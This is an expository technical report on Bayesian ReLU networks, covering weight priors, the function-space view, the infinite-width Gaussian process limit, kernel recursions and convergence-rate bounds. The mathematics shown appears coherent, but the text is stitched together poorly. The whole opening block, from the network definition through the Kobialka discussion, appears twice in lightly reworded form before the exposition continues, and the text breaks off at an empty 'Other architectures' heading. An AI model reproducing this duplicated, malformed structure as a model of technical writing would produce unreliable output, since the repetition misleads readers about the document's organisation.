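# Deep Bayesian ReLU Networks as Gaussian Processes, and How Prior Variance Scales with Depth

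## Random networks as distributions over functions

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and updates it using data. Each setting of the weights gives one function, so a distribution over weights defines a distribution over functions. The theory of wide random networks is mostly about the distribution over functions.

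Bayesian networks are appealing in practice because they estimate uncertainty. An ordinary trained network returns one output per input, often with more confidence than its accuracy warrants. A Bayesian network averages over many plausible weight settings, and the spread among their outputs measures how much uncertainty remains given the training data. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, expect that spread to widen far from the training data. Whether it does, and by how much, depends partly on the prior.

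### The network

In a fully connected network every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. Take an input x made of d numbers, L hidden layers, and N units in each hidden layer. N is the width and L the depth. A unit first computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of what it receives plus a constant called the bias. It then applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), φ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, with W for weights and b for biases:

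```
z_i^0(x) = b_i^0 + Σ_k W_ik^0 x_k                 (k = 1, …, d)

z_i^l(x) = b_i^l + Σ_j W_ij^l φ(z_j^(l−1)(x))     (j = 1, …, N;  l = 1, …, L)

f(x) = z_1^L(x)
```

The superscript counts the ReLUs applied to the signal so far. So z^0 holds the pre-activations of the first hidden layer, z^(L−1) holds those of the last, and z^L holds the output, which has no ReLU applied to it. One output is enough for most purposes. This indexing comes from *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017).

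Even a small network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of width 100 and one output has 21,401 weights and biases.

### The prior on the weights

The usual prior makes all of these parameters independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Every bias has variance σ_b². Every weight has variance σ_w²/N, except in the first layer, where the variance is σ_w²/d because the sum runs over the d inputs.

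Dividing the weight variance by N keeps the variance of a pre-activation, which sums N terms, from growing in proportion to N. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, use the same scaling for this reason. It makes σ_w² comparable between networks of different widths, but each weight then has variance σ_w²/N rather than σ_w². With σ_w² = 2 and N = 100, each weight has variance 2/100 = 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14. In the first layer of the same network, with 10 inputs, the variance is 2/10 = 0.2.

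Many Bayesian neural networks use a prior that doesn't divide the weight variance by the width N. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) describes the standard Gaussian as a common default, chosen because it looks uninformative. Under this prior, every weight has variance 1 whatever the width, so σ_w² = N in the notation above.

| Width N | Weight variance if σ_w² = 2 | σ_w² if weight variance = 1 |
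| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1,000 |

At width 100 the two priors differ by a factor of 50 in the variance of every weight above the first layer.

Papers also differ in how they count layers. Arbel and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, let L be the number of hidden layers. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, count weight matrices, so their L is one larger for the same network.

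### From prior to posterior, and to predictions

Write w for all the weights and biases together and D for a dataset of inputs x with observed targets y. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data if the weights were w. In regression one commonly assumes that each target equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise, and then the likelihood is high for weights whose function passes close to the data points. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior p(w) to give the posterior, the distribution of the weights once the data are in:

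```
p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D),    where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw
```

For a network, the integral has no closed form and runs over every parameter (21,401 in the small example), so practitioners approximate the posterior by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution.

To predict the target y* at a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. This gives the posterior predictive distribution, ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw. Replacing the posterior with the prior p(w) gives the prior predictive distribution, which describes the model's predictions before it has any data. Arbel and colleagues define it for the noisy target y*, while Noci and colleagues use the term for the network's output f(x), which is the meaning used from here on. The difference is small, since independent noise only adds its variance to the output's.

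The prior predictive distribution is easy to simulate:

1. Draw all the weights and biases from the prior.
2. Compute f(x) at a chosen input x.
3. Repeat with fresh draws, some thousands of times, and plot a histogram of the results.

The histogram approximates the prior predictive distribution at x, whose variance is called the prior variance at x. This is the variance of the network's output, not of its weights, so a network whose weights each have variance 0.02 can have a prior variance far above or below 0.02.

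One draw of the weights fixes the network's output at every input, so it defines a function. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) builds the statistics of networks from this fact. Since no draw is special, it studies the ensemble of functions and its averages.

### Why the functions matter more than the weights

A single weight in a network means little on its own, because many weight settings compute exactly the same function. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit and no ReLU, which computes f(x) = w₁w₂x. A slope of 6 can come from the weights (1, 6), (2, 3), (−2, −3) or infinitely many other pairs.

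ReLU networks share most of this redundancy. For any c > 0, φ(cz) = cφ(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's bias and incoming weights by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the function unchanged. Swapping two units of a hidden layer, along with all their connections, also changes nothing, and a layer of 100 units has 100! such orderings, about 10^158. (Flipping signs in pairs, as in the example with slope 6, does not generally work once a ReLU sits between the weights.)

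The prior density of a weight setting is therefore a poor guide to the probability of the function it computes. Under a standard normal prior, the pair (1, 6) has a density about 270,000 times lower than the pair (√6, √6), yet both give the line with slope 6. Finding the probability of slopes near 6 requires adding up the contributions of all the pairs that produce them. For a deep network, nobody can do this by inspecting the weights.

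The distribution over functions depends as much on how the weights enter the model as on their prior. If w₁ and w₂ have independent standard normal priors, f(x) = w₁ + w₂x generates lines with random slopes and intercepts, while f(x) = w₁w₂x generates only lines through the origin, with slopes that are not normally distributed. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) make this point in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, writing that the prior over parameters, "in isolation, has no meaning".

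They support this with an experiment on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. They drew its weights from a zero-mean Gaussian prior and, without training the network, measured how strongly its outputs for pairs of handwritten digits correlated across draws. Pairs showing the same digit correlated more than pairs showing different digits at every prior scale they tried. The weight prior contains no information about digits, but images of the same digit share many pixels, so part of the effect probably comes from the inputs rather than the architecture.

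*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) calls the distribution over functions the "functional prior" and describes the effect of weight priors on it as "uncontrolled". Fortuin adds that the standard normal prior is far from neutral even in weight space, because in many dimensions it concentrates on a thin spherical shell. For the 21,401 parameters above, nearly every draw has a length within about 2 of 146.

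Kobialka and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that weight priors have more content than their reputation suggests. Their reason is that in networks with more units than the task needs, the posterior of individual weights comes to resemble the prior. In the example without ReLUs, if there are M hidden units and the data fix the overall slope at β, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows, and the covariance between a unit's two weights shrinks as β/M. This makes the weights' posterior predictable in advance, but it also means that the data can determine the function completely while leaving each weight almost as uncertain as before. I think this strengthens the case for studying functions.

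## Random networks as distributions over functions

A Bayesian neural network has weights that are random variables instead of fixed numbers. Its designer starts with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and updates it using data. Each setting of the weights gives one function, so a distribution over weights defines a distribution over functions. The theory of wide random networks is mostly about this second distribution.

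Bayesian neural networks are useful in practice because they estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. An ordinary trained network returns one output per input, often with more confidence than its accuracy warrants. A Bayesian neural network averages over many plausible weight settings, and the spread among their outputs measures the uncertainty that remains given the data. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, expect that spread to widen far from the training data. The size of the spread depends partly on the prior.

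### The network

In a fully connected network every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. Take an input x made of d numbers, L hidden layers, and N units in each hidden layer. N is the width and L the depth. A unit first computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of what it receives plus a constant called the bias. It then applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), φ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, with W for weights and b for biases:

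```
z_i^0(x) = b_i^0 + Σ_k W_ik^0 x_k                 (k = 1, …, d)

z_i^l(x) = b_i^l + Σ_j W_ij^l φ(z_j^(l−1)(x))     (j = 1, …, N;  l = 1, …, L)

f(x) = z_1^L(x)
```

The superscript counts how many ReLU layers the signal has passed through. Thus z^0 holds the pre-activations of the first hidden layer, z^(L−1) those of the last hidden layer, and z^L the output, which has no ReLU applied to it. One output is enough for most purposes. This indexing comes from *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017).

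Even a small network has many parameters. One with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of width 100 and one output has 21,401 weights and biases.

### The prior on the weights

The usual prior makes all of these parameters independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Every bias has variance σ_b². Every weight has variance σ_w²/N, except in the first layer, where the variance is σ_w²/d because the sum runs over the d inputs.

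We divide the weight variance by N because a pre-activation sums N terms. If the weight variance stayed fixed as the layer grew, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to N. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) use the same scaling in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* to prevent that divergence. The scaling makes σ_w² comparable between networks of different widths, but each weight has variance σ_w²/N rather than σ_w². With σ_w² = 2 and N = 100, each weight has variance 2/100 = 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14. In the first layer of the same network, with 10 inputs, the variance is 2/10 = 0.2.

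In many Bayesian networks, the weight variance is not divided by the width N. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) describes the standard Gaussian as a common default, which practitioners choose because it looks uninformative. This prior gives every weight variance 1 at any width, so σ_w² = N in the notation above.

| Width N | Weight variance if σ_w² = 2 | σ_w² if weight variance = 1 |
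| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1,000 |

At width 100 the two priors differ by a factor of 50 in the variance of every weight above the first layer.

Papers also differ in how they count layers. Arbel and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, let L be the number of hidden layers. In *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) let L be the number of weight matrices, so their L is one larger for the same network.

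### From prior to posterior, and to predictions

Write w for all the weights and biases together and D for a dataset of inputs x with observed targets y. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data if the weights were w. In regression one commonly assumes that each target equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise, and then the likelihood is high for weights whose function passes close to the data points. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior p(w) to give the posterior, the distribution of the weights once the data are in:

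```
p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D),    where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw
```

The integral runs over every parameter of the network and generally has no closed form, so practitioners approximate the posterior by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution.

A Bayesian network predicts the target y* at a new input x* by averaging the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw. Replacing the posterior with the prior p(w) gives the prior predictive distribution, which describes the model's predictions before it has any data. Arbel and colleagues define it for the noisy target y*, while Noci and colleagues define it for the network's output f(x). This report uses the second definition because it is more convenient for studying the network alone. The difference is small, since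 independent noise only adds its own variance to that of the output.

The prior predictive distribution is easy to simulate:

1. Draw all the weights and biases from the prior.
2. Compute f(x) at a chosen input x.
3. Repeat with fresh draws, some thousands of times, and plot a histogram of the results.

The histogram approximates the prior predictive distribution at x, whose variance is the prior variance at x. Prior variance describes the network's output, not its weights, so a network whose weights each have variance 0.02 can have a prior variance far above or below 0.02.

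One draw of the weights fixes the network's output at every input, so it defines a function. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, uses this as the starting point for the statistics of networks. Since no draw is privileged, the statistics concern the ensemble of functions and its averages.

### Why the functions matter more than the weights

A single weight means very little, because many weight settings compute the same function. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit and no ReLU, which computes f(x) = w₁w₂x. Infinitely many pairs of weights give a slope of 6, including (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3).

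ReLU networks share most of this redundancy. For any c > 0, φ(cz) = cφ(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's bias and incoming weights by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the function unchanged. Swapping two units of a hidden layer, along with all their connections, also changes nothing, and a layer of 100 units has 100! such orderings, about 10^158. (Flipping signs in pairs, as in the example with slope 6, does not generally work once a ReLU sits between the weights.)

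The prior density of a weight setting is therefore a poor guide to the probability of the function it computes. Under a standard normal prior, the weight pair (1, 6) has a density about 270,000 times lower than (√6, √6), yet both give the line with slope 6. To find the probability of slopes near 6, one has to integrate the density over all the pairs that produce them. For a deep network, inspecting the weights is not enough to compute this integral.

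How the weights enter the model matters just as much. With the same independent standard normal priors on w₁ and w₂, the model f(x) = w₁ + w₂x generates lines with random slopes and intercepts, while f(x) = w₁w₂x generates only lines through the origin, with slopes that are not normally distributed. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) therefore remark in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the prior over parameters, "in isolation, has no meaning".

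They also drew the weights of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, from a zero-mean Gaussian prior and, without training it, measured how strongly its outputs for pairs of handwritten digits correlated across draws. Pairs showing the same digit correlated more than pairs showing different digits at every prior scale they tried. The weight prior contains no information about digits, but images of the same digit share many pixels, so part of the effect probably comes from the inputs rather than the architecture.

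The paper *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) calls the distribution over functions the "functional prior" and describes the effect of weight priors on it as "uncontrolled". Fortuin adds that the standard normal prior is far from neutral even in weight space, because in many dimensions it concentrates on a thin spherical shell. For the 21,401 parameters above, nearly every draw has a length between about 144 and 148.

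Kobialka and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that weight priors are more meaningful than their reputation suggests, because in networks with more units than the task needs, the posterior of individual weights comes to resemble the prior. In the example without ReLUs, suppose there are M hidden units and the data fix the overall slope at β. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance, and the covariance between a unit's two weights shrinks as β/M. This makes the weights' posterior predictable in advance, but it also means the data can determine the function while leaving each weight almost as uncertain as before, which if anything strengthens the case for studying functions.

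### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. Means and covariances completely determine such a distribution, so a mean function and a kernel K(x, x'), the covariance of f(x) and f(x'), specify the process.

For the random networks above, the mean is zero at every input because the output layer's weights and bias have mean zero and are independent of the layers below. The kernel K(x, x') is therefore the average of f(x)f(x') over draws of the weights, and K(x, x) is the prior variance at x.

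Take two inputs, each with prior variance 1, and a covariance of 0.9 between the outputs:

```
K(x, x)    K(x, x')          1     0.9
                       =
K(x', x)   K(x', x')         0.9   1
```

Before f(x) is known, f(x') has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If f(x) = 1, the mean of f(x') becomes 0.9 and its variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a standard deviation of 0.44. High correlation thus means that a sampled function takes similar values at the two inputs. If the covariance were 0, learning f(x) would not change the distribution of f(x'). The two values would always be equal if the covariance were 1, and if that held for every pair of inputs, each sampled function would be constant.

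When the variances are not 1, the correlation is K(x, x') / √(K(x, x) K(x', x')). Multiplying the whole matrix by 100 multiplies the variances by 100 and makes every sampled function ten times larger, but it doesn't change the correlations.

The line f(x) = w₁ + w₂x with standard normal weights is a Gaussian process with kernel K(x, x') = 1 + xx'. At inputs 1 and 2 the variances are 2 and 5 and the covariance is 3, a correlation of 0.95. At inputs 1 and −1 the covariance is 0. The kernel gives these values without sampling any lines, which is why *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2025) contrasts kernels, which determine how sampled functions behave, with independent Gaussian priors on weights, which rarely constrain the output in a meaningful way.

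The mean and kernel of a Gaussian process determine its whole distribution. Other random functions with finite variance also have a mean and kernel, but these don't generally determine the distribution. For example, if w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal weights, f(x) = w₁x and f(x) = w₁w₂x both have mean zero and kernel xx', but only the first has a Gaussian slope. A network with hidden layers also multiplies weights together, so its outputs are not exactly Gaussian at finite width.

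The central limit theorem makes the distribution Gaussian again in wide networks. The sum of n independent, identically distributed random vectors with mean zero and finite covariance matrix C, divided by √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C as n grows. Each pre-activation in such a network is a sum of many terms of this kind.

What distribution over functions does the ReLU network defined above have when its hidden layers are wide, and how does its prior variance, K(x, x), change with depth?

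## Why a wide random network becomes a Gaussian process

When the hidden layers are wide, the prior distribution over functions is close to a Gaussian process. For a network with one hidden layer, this follows almost entirely from the central limit theorem, as Neal (1994) showed in *Priors for Infinite Networks* (later a chapter of Neal's 1996 book). Neal studied the limit of infinitely many hidden units because, if that limit is reasonable, a Bayesian does not need to keep the network small to avoid overfitting. Deeper networks take more work because the usual central limit theorem requires independent terms, and the units above the first hidden layer are not independent.

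### One hidden layer

Drop the superscripts and write z_j(x) for the pre-activation of hidden unit j. The network computes

```
f(x) = b + Σ_j W_j φ(z_j(x))        (j = 1, …, N)
```

Each z_j is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed inputs, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is exactly a Gaussian process at any width, with kernel K⁰(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x')/d. The ReLU output φ(z_j(x)) is not Gaussian, since it is zero half of the time. But each unit has its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, so the terms W_j φ(z_j(x)) are independent for different j, and they all have the same distribution.

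Each term has mean zero, and because the weight variance is σ_w²/N, the sum of the N terms has variance σ_w² E[φ(z(x))²] for any N. The standard normal prior lacks this scaling, so a network with that prior has no infinite-width limit. In a ReLU network without biases, omitting the scaling changes only the scale of the output distribution, not its shape, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by that constant.

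Now take two inputs. The pair (W_j φ(z_j(x)), W_j φ(z_j(x'))) is a random vector, and the vectors for different units are again independent and identically distributed. The multivariate central limit theorem applies to their sum, and it applies equally to any finite number of inputs. In the limit the outputs are jointly normal with mean zero and kernel

```
K¹(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x'))]
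```

where the average is over the Gaussian process z with kernel K⁰. Dropping an input from the set simply drops its row and column from the covariance matrix, so the limits for different sets of inputs agree with one another. A standard result, the Kolmogorov extension theorem, then guarantees that a single random function has all of these distributions at once.

The kurtosis, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, gives one check on how quickly the Gaussian shape appears. It is 3 for every normal distribution. Without biases, a single ReLU term W_j φ(z_j(x)) has kurtosis 18, and the sum of N of them has kurtosis 3 + 15/N, which is 4.5 at width 10 and 3.15 at width 100.

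Neal's argument proves that a limit exists but doesn't compute the average that defines its kernel. Williams (1997), in *Computing with infinite networks*, found the first closed forms, for hidden units that apply either the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve) or a Gaussian bump. For the error function, when the inputs are long vectors, the average product of two hidden activations is close to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. Inputs that point in opposite directions therefore have a correlation near −1. Williams pointed out that such formulas can make it easier to predict with an infinite network than with a finite one. He also compared the predictions of finite networks with one input to those of the matching Gaussian process. Agreement typically took hundreds of hidden units, though ten seemed to be enough for some datasets.

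### Outputs that share hidden units

Suppose the network has two outputs, f₁ and f₂, which combine the same hidden units using separate weights. Their covariance is zero at any width, because the weights into f₁ and those into f₂ are independent with mean zero. They can still be dependent at finite width, because they share hidden units. If many of these units happen to be strongly active at x, both outputs are likely to be far from zero, whether positive or negative. This dependence disappears as the width goes to infinity.

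This dependence fades with width. For a ReLU network without biases, the correlation between f₁(x)² and f₂(x)² is 5/(2N + 15), which is 0.14 at width 10, 0.023 at width 100 and 0.0025 at width 1,000. In the limit the two outputs are jointly normal with zero covariance, and therefore independent. If the noise on the two targets is also independent, data on one output then have no effect on the predictions for the other. Such an effect would be useful in many applications, and *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) lists its absence as a drawback of independent Gaussian weights.

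### Two or more hidden layers

The argument cannot be repeated unchanged with the second hidden layer in place of the first. Two units of the second hidden layer, like the outputs f₁ and f₂ above, have separate incoming weights but share all the units below, so at finite width they are uncorrelated but still dependent. They are independent draws from one distribution only conditionally on the activations of the first hidden layer. Their pre-activations are also not exactly normal.

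If the pre-activations of one layer were exactly normal, and independent between units, those of the next layer would converge to a normal distribution by the one-layer argument. Matthews and colleagues attribute this lemma to Hazan and Jaakkola. They identify the harder part as the finite network, where both assumptions are only approximately true and the speed at which one layer approaches its limit could in principle alter the distribution in the layers above.

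A rough calculation suggests why it doesn't. The average of N terms with variance v and pairwise covariance c has variance v/N + (1 − 1/N)c. If the terms are independent, c is zero and the average settles to a constant as N grows. The squared activations in the second hidden layer have a positive c, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, like the correlation between f₁² and f₂², so the variance of their average still goes to zero. If some layer below remains narrow, c stays fixed and the variance does not go to zero.

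Lee and colleagues avoid the difficulty by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting at the input. The first hidden layer is already infinite when the second starts to grow, so the second layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian and independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem is enough at every step. The weakness is that no sequence of actual networks grows this way, because all the layers below the growing one are already infinitely wide. An appendix to their paper gives another derivation, which integrates over the intermediate layers and doesn't depend on the order of the limits when the weights are Gaussian.

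Matthews and colleagues let all the layers grow together. Their theorem, in the notation used here, has these conditions:

- The number of hidden layers L is fixed, and the weights and biases are independent and normal, with weight variances that shrink as one over the width.
- The width of every hidden layer increases strictly along the sequence of networks. The layers need not be equally wide or grow at the same rate, so widths of n, n² and n³ would do.
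- The activation function φ is continuous and has a "linear envelope", meaning that |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m.
- The set of inputs is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The output then converges in distribution to a Gaussian process with mean zero, whose kernel comes from applying the one-layer formula repeatedly:

```
K^l(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

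(u, v) normal, mean zero, with variances K^(l−1)(x, x), K^(l−1)(x', x')
and covariance K^(l−1)(x, x')
```

The next section evaluates this average for the ReLU.

The linear envelope keeps the activation function from producing extreme values too often. Most common activation functions satisfy this condition, including the ReLU (with c = 0 and m = 1), but an exponential does not. To show how convergence can fail without the envelope, Matthews and colleagues construct a function that turns a standard normal variable into a Cauchy variable. The Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so sums of such activations cannot converge to a normal distribution.

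The restriction to countable inputs is mild for prediction, since any dataset is finite. It does exclude properties that involve a continuum of inputs, such as whether the sampled functions are continuous or how large they get on an interval. An earlier version of the work covered only the ReLU and required the layers to grow at particular rates. The authors conjectured that neither restriction was necessary, and the general theorem confirmed this.

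### How the proof works

The proof relies on exchangeability instead of independence. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as is true of the units in a hidden layer. The steps for one layer l are as follows.

1. Choose finitely many inputs and a coefficient α_x for each, and consider the single number T = Σ_x α_x (z^l(x) − b^l), a weighted combination of one unit's pre-activations without the bias. A random vector converges to a normal vector exactly when every such combination converges to the matching normal variable, so it is enough to study T.
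2. Rearrange T by hidden unit instead of by input. This gives T = (1/√N) Σ_j γ_j, where γ_j = σ_w ε_j Σ_x α_x φ(z_j^(l−1)(x)) collects everything that passes through unit j, and ε_j is a standard normal variable.
3. Given the activations two layers down, the γ_j are independent and identically distributed. By de Finetti's theorem they are therefore exchangeable.
4. Apply a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, which Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher proved in 1958.

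That theorem requires the γ_j to be uncorrelated, which follows from the independent, mean-zero weights. Their third absolute moment must also grow more slowly than √N, which is plausible because it should approach a constant. The last condition, and the hardest to prove, is that the average of γ₁²γ₂² tends to the square of the limiting variance, as it would if γ₁² and γ₂² were independent. Matthews and colleagues prove this by induction from the input upwards. At each layer they combine the convergence already proved for the layers below with a bound showing that rare, very large values contribute little to the averages.

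### Layers that are Gaussian given the layer below

There is another way to see the result, which I find more transparent and which underlies much of the recent work on error rates. Fix the activations of layer l − 1. The pre-activations of layer l are then sums of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so at every width they are exactly jointly normal, and different units are exactly independent. Their covariance is the empirical kernel

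```
K̂^l(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(z_j^(l−1)(x)) φ(z_j^(l−1)(x'))
```

which differs from the limiting kernel only in that an average over N actual units replaces the expectation. A finite network's output is thus a mixture of Gaussians, with a covariance that varies from one draw of the lower layers to the next. All of the departure from a Gaussian process comes from this variation, and the limit follows if the empirical kernel concentrates around a fixed value.

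For one hidden layer with σ_w² = 2, no biases and an input at which the hidden pre-activations have variance 1, the empirical variance K̂(x, x) has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/N), which is 0.22 at width 100 and 0.07 at width 1,000. The excess kurtosis of 15/N found above is three times the variance of K̂(x, x), so the two calculations agree. In a deeper network, each layer adds fluctuations to those from earlier layers. A later section covers networks whose depth grows along with their width.

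Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, make this argument rigorous, with explicit error rates. They work through the network's computation step by step, generating the finite network and its infinite-width counterpart from the same Gaussian noise at each matrix multiplication. The gap between the two networks then depends only on the difference between their conditional means and covariances. The concentration of the empirical kernels at earlier steps bounds this difference, and that concentration follows from the small gap between the networks at those steps.

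### How fast finite networks approach the limit

Matthews and colleagues measured the convergence by comparing the outputs of 2,000 independent random ReLU networks with 2,000 samples from the limiting Gaussian process. The networks had σ_w² = 0.8 and σ_b² = 0.2, and the 10 inputs were drawn from a standard normal distribution in 4 dimensions. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average values under the two distributions, over a fixed class of smooth functions. They repeated each comparison 20 times. Since the discrepancy has no natural unit, they also computed it, for reference, between two ordinary Gaussian processes whose functions vary over distances that differ by a factor of two.

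The experiments used three ways of widening the network. In the simplest, all hidden layers had the same width n. In the other two, the widths rose or fell from layer to layer, so three hidden layers with n = 50 had widths of 50, 100 and 150, or the reverse. The discrepancy fell towards zero as the networks widened, in all three cases and at every depth. At a given width, it was larger for deeper networks. Networks with uneven widths converged faster than those with equal widths, which is unsurprising because they use more units for the same n.

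The choice of variances probably makes the deep networks look closer to Gaussian. With these values the prior variance tends to 1/3 as depth grows, and the output bias, which is Gaussian at any width, contributes 0.2 to this limit. A network without biases would lack this Gaussian component and would presumably need to be wider to match the Gaussian process as closely.

The theorem does not give a convergence rate. Williams expected an error of order N^(−1/2) from experience with the central limit theorem, but proofs came much later. Most of them measure the error with a Wasserstein distance. The distance W₂ is the smallest root mean square distance between paired draws, over all ways of pairing draws from the two distributions. W₁ uses the mean distance instead, W_p uses the p-th power, and W₁ is never larger than W₂. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks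 to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) collects a dozen such results, including work by Basteri and Trevisan (2024), Trevisan (2023), Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) and Favaro and colleagues (2025). The table lists some of these results, along with the bound from Agazzi and colleagues.

| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Activation | Distance | Error bound |
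| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basteri and Trevisan | any number | finite set | Lipschitz | W₂ | N^(−1/2) |
| Trevisan | any number | finite set, invertible covariance | Lipschitz | W_p | N^(−1) |
| Agazzi and colleagues | any number, many architectures | finite set | Lipschitz | W_p | N^(−1/2) |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | any number (rate for one) | sphere in d dimensions | Lipschitz | W₁, largest error over all inputs | just slower than N^(−1/(8d−2)) |
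| Favaro and colleagues | any number | ball | smooth | W₂, including derivatives | N^(−1/8) |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | one | any closed, bounded set | polynomial | W₂, largest error over all inputs | N^(−1/2) |

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The ReLU is Lipschitz, so the results in the first three rows are enough to show that a ReLU network's outputs at finitely many inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. The better rate of N^(−1) also requires the limiting covariance matrix at those inputs to be invertible. In a ReLU network without biases, the matrix for the inputs x and 2x is singular because f(2x) = 2f(x).

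The mixture picture explains why both N^(−1/2) and N^(−1) appear. A single network's empirical kernel differs from its limit by about N^(−1/2). Averaging over many networks largely cancels these errors, since some are positive and others negative, and leaves an error of the order of the kernel's variance, 1/N. The kurtosis, 3 + 15/N, approaches the Gaussian value of 3 at the same rate.

Wiederhold and colleagues find that, for polynomial activations, the constant in Basteri and Trevisan's bound grows at most like √n with the number of inputs n. This makes the bound of order √(n/N) for a network of width N, so it is informative only if the width exceeds the number of inputs. For 10,000 training points, a width of 1,000 would guarantee nothing. Measuring the error per input removes the growth. By applying this to ever denser sets of inputs in a closed, bounded region, they bound the largest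 error anywhere in the region at the full rate of N^(−1/2). Earlier bounds at that rate applied only to inputs on a sphere.

The result covers one hidden layer and polynomial activations, so it does not apply to ReLU networks. Of the functional bounds in the table, only the one by Balasubramanian and colleagues covers the ReLU. For 10-dimensional inputs its exponent is about 1/78, so halving the bound requires a network about 2^78 times wider. I read this as a limit of the present proofs more than a description of real networks, since neither the kurtosis calculation nor the discrepancy experiment shows convergence that slow.

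Agazzi and colleagues bound the error of the Gaussian approximation for all hidden layers and outputs jointly by a constant times the sum of 1/√(width) over the hidden layers. The constant depends on the inputs, the activation functions and the network's structure, so the bound alone does not establish how the error changes with depth.

The weights need not be Gaussian either. According to *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Hanin (2023) was the first to prove that deep networks with non-Gaussian weights have the same limit. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* adds convergence rates using Lindeberg's method, which replaces the original random variables with Gaussian ones and bounds the effect. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) derives bounds that depend explicitly on the variances and the other settings of the network. It also notes that if the limiting kernel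 shrinks towards zero with depth, the distance between the network and the Gaussian process shrinks partly because both outputs are nearly zero. Dividing the outputs by the standard deviation first then gives a slower rate. This applies to ReLU networks whose variance vanishes with depth.

These results all concern the prior. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved that the exact posterior over functions also converges, and its limit is the posterior obtained by using the limiting Gaussian process as the prior.

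### Other architectures

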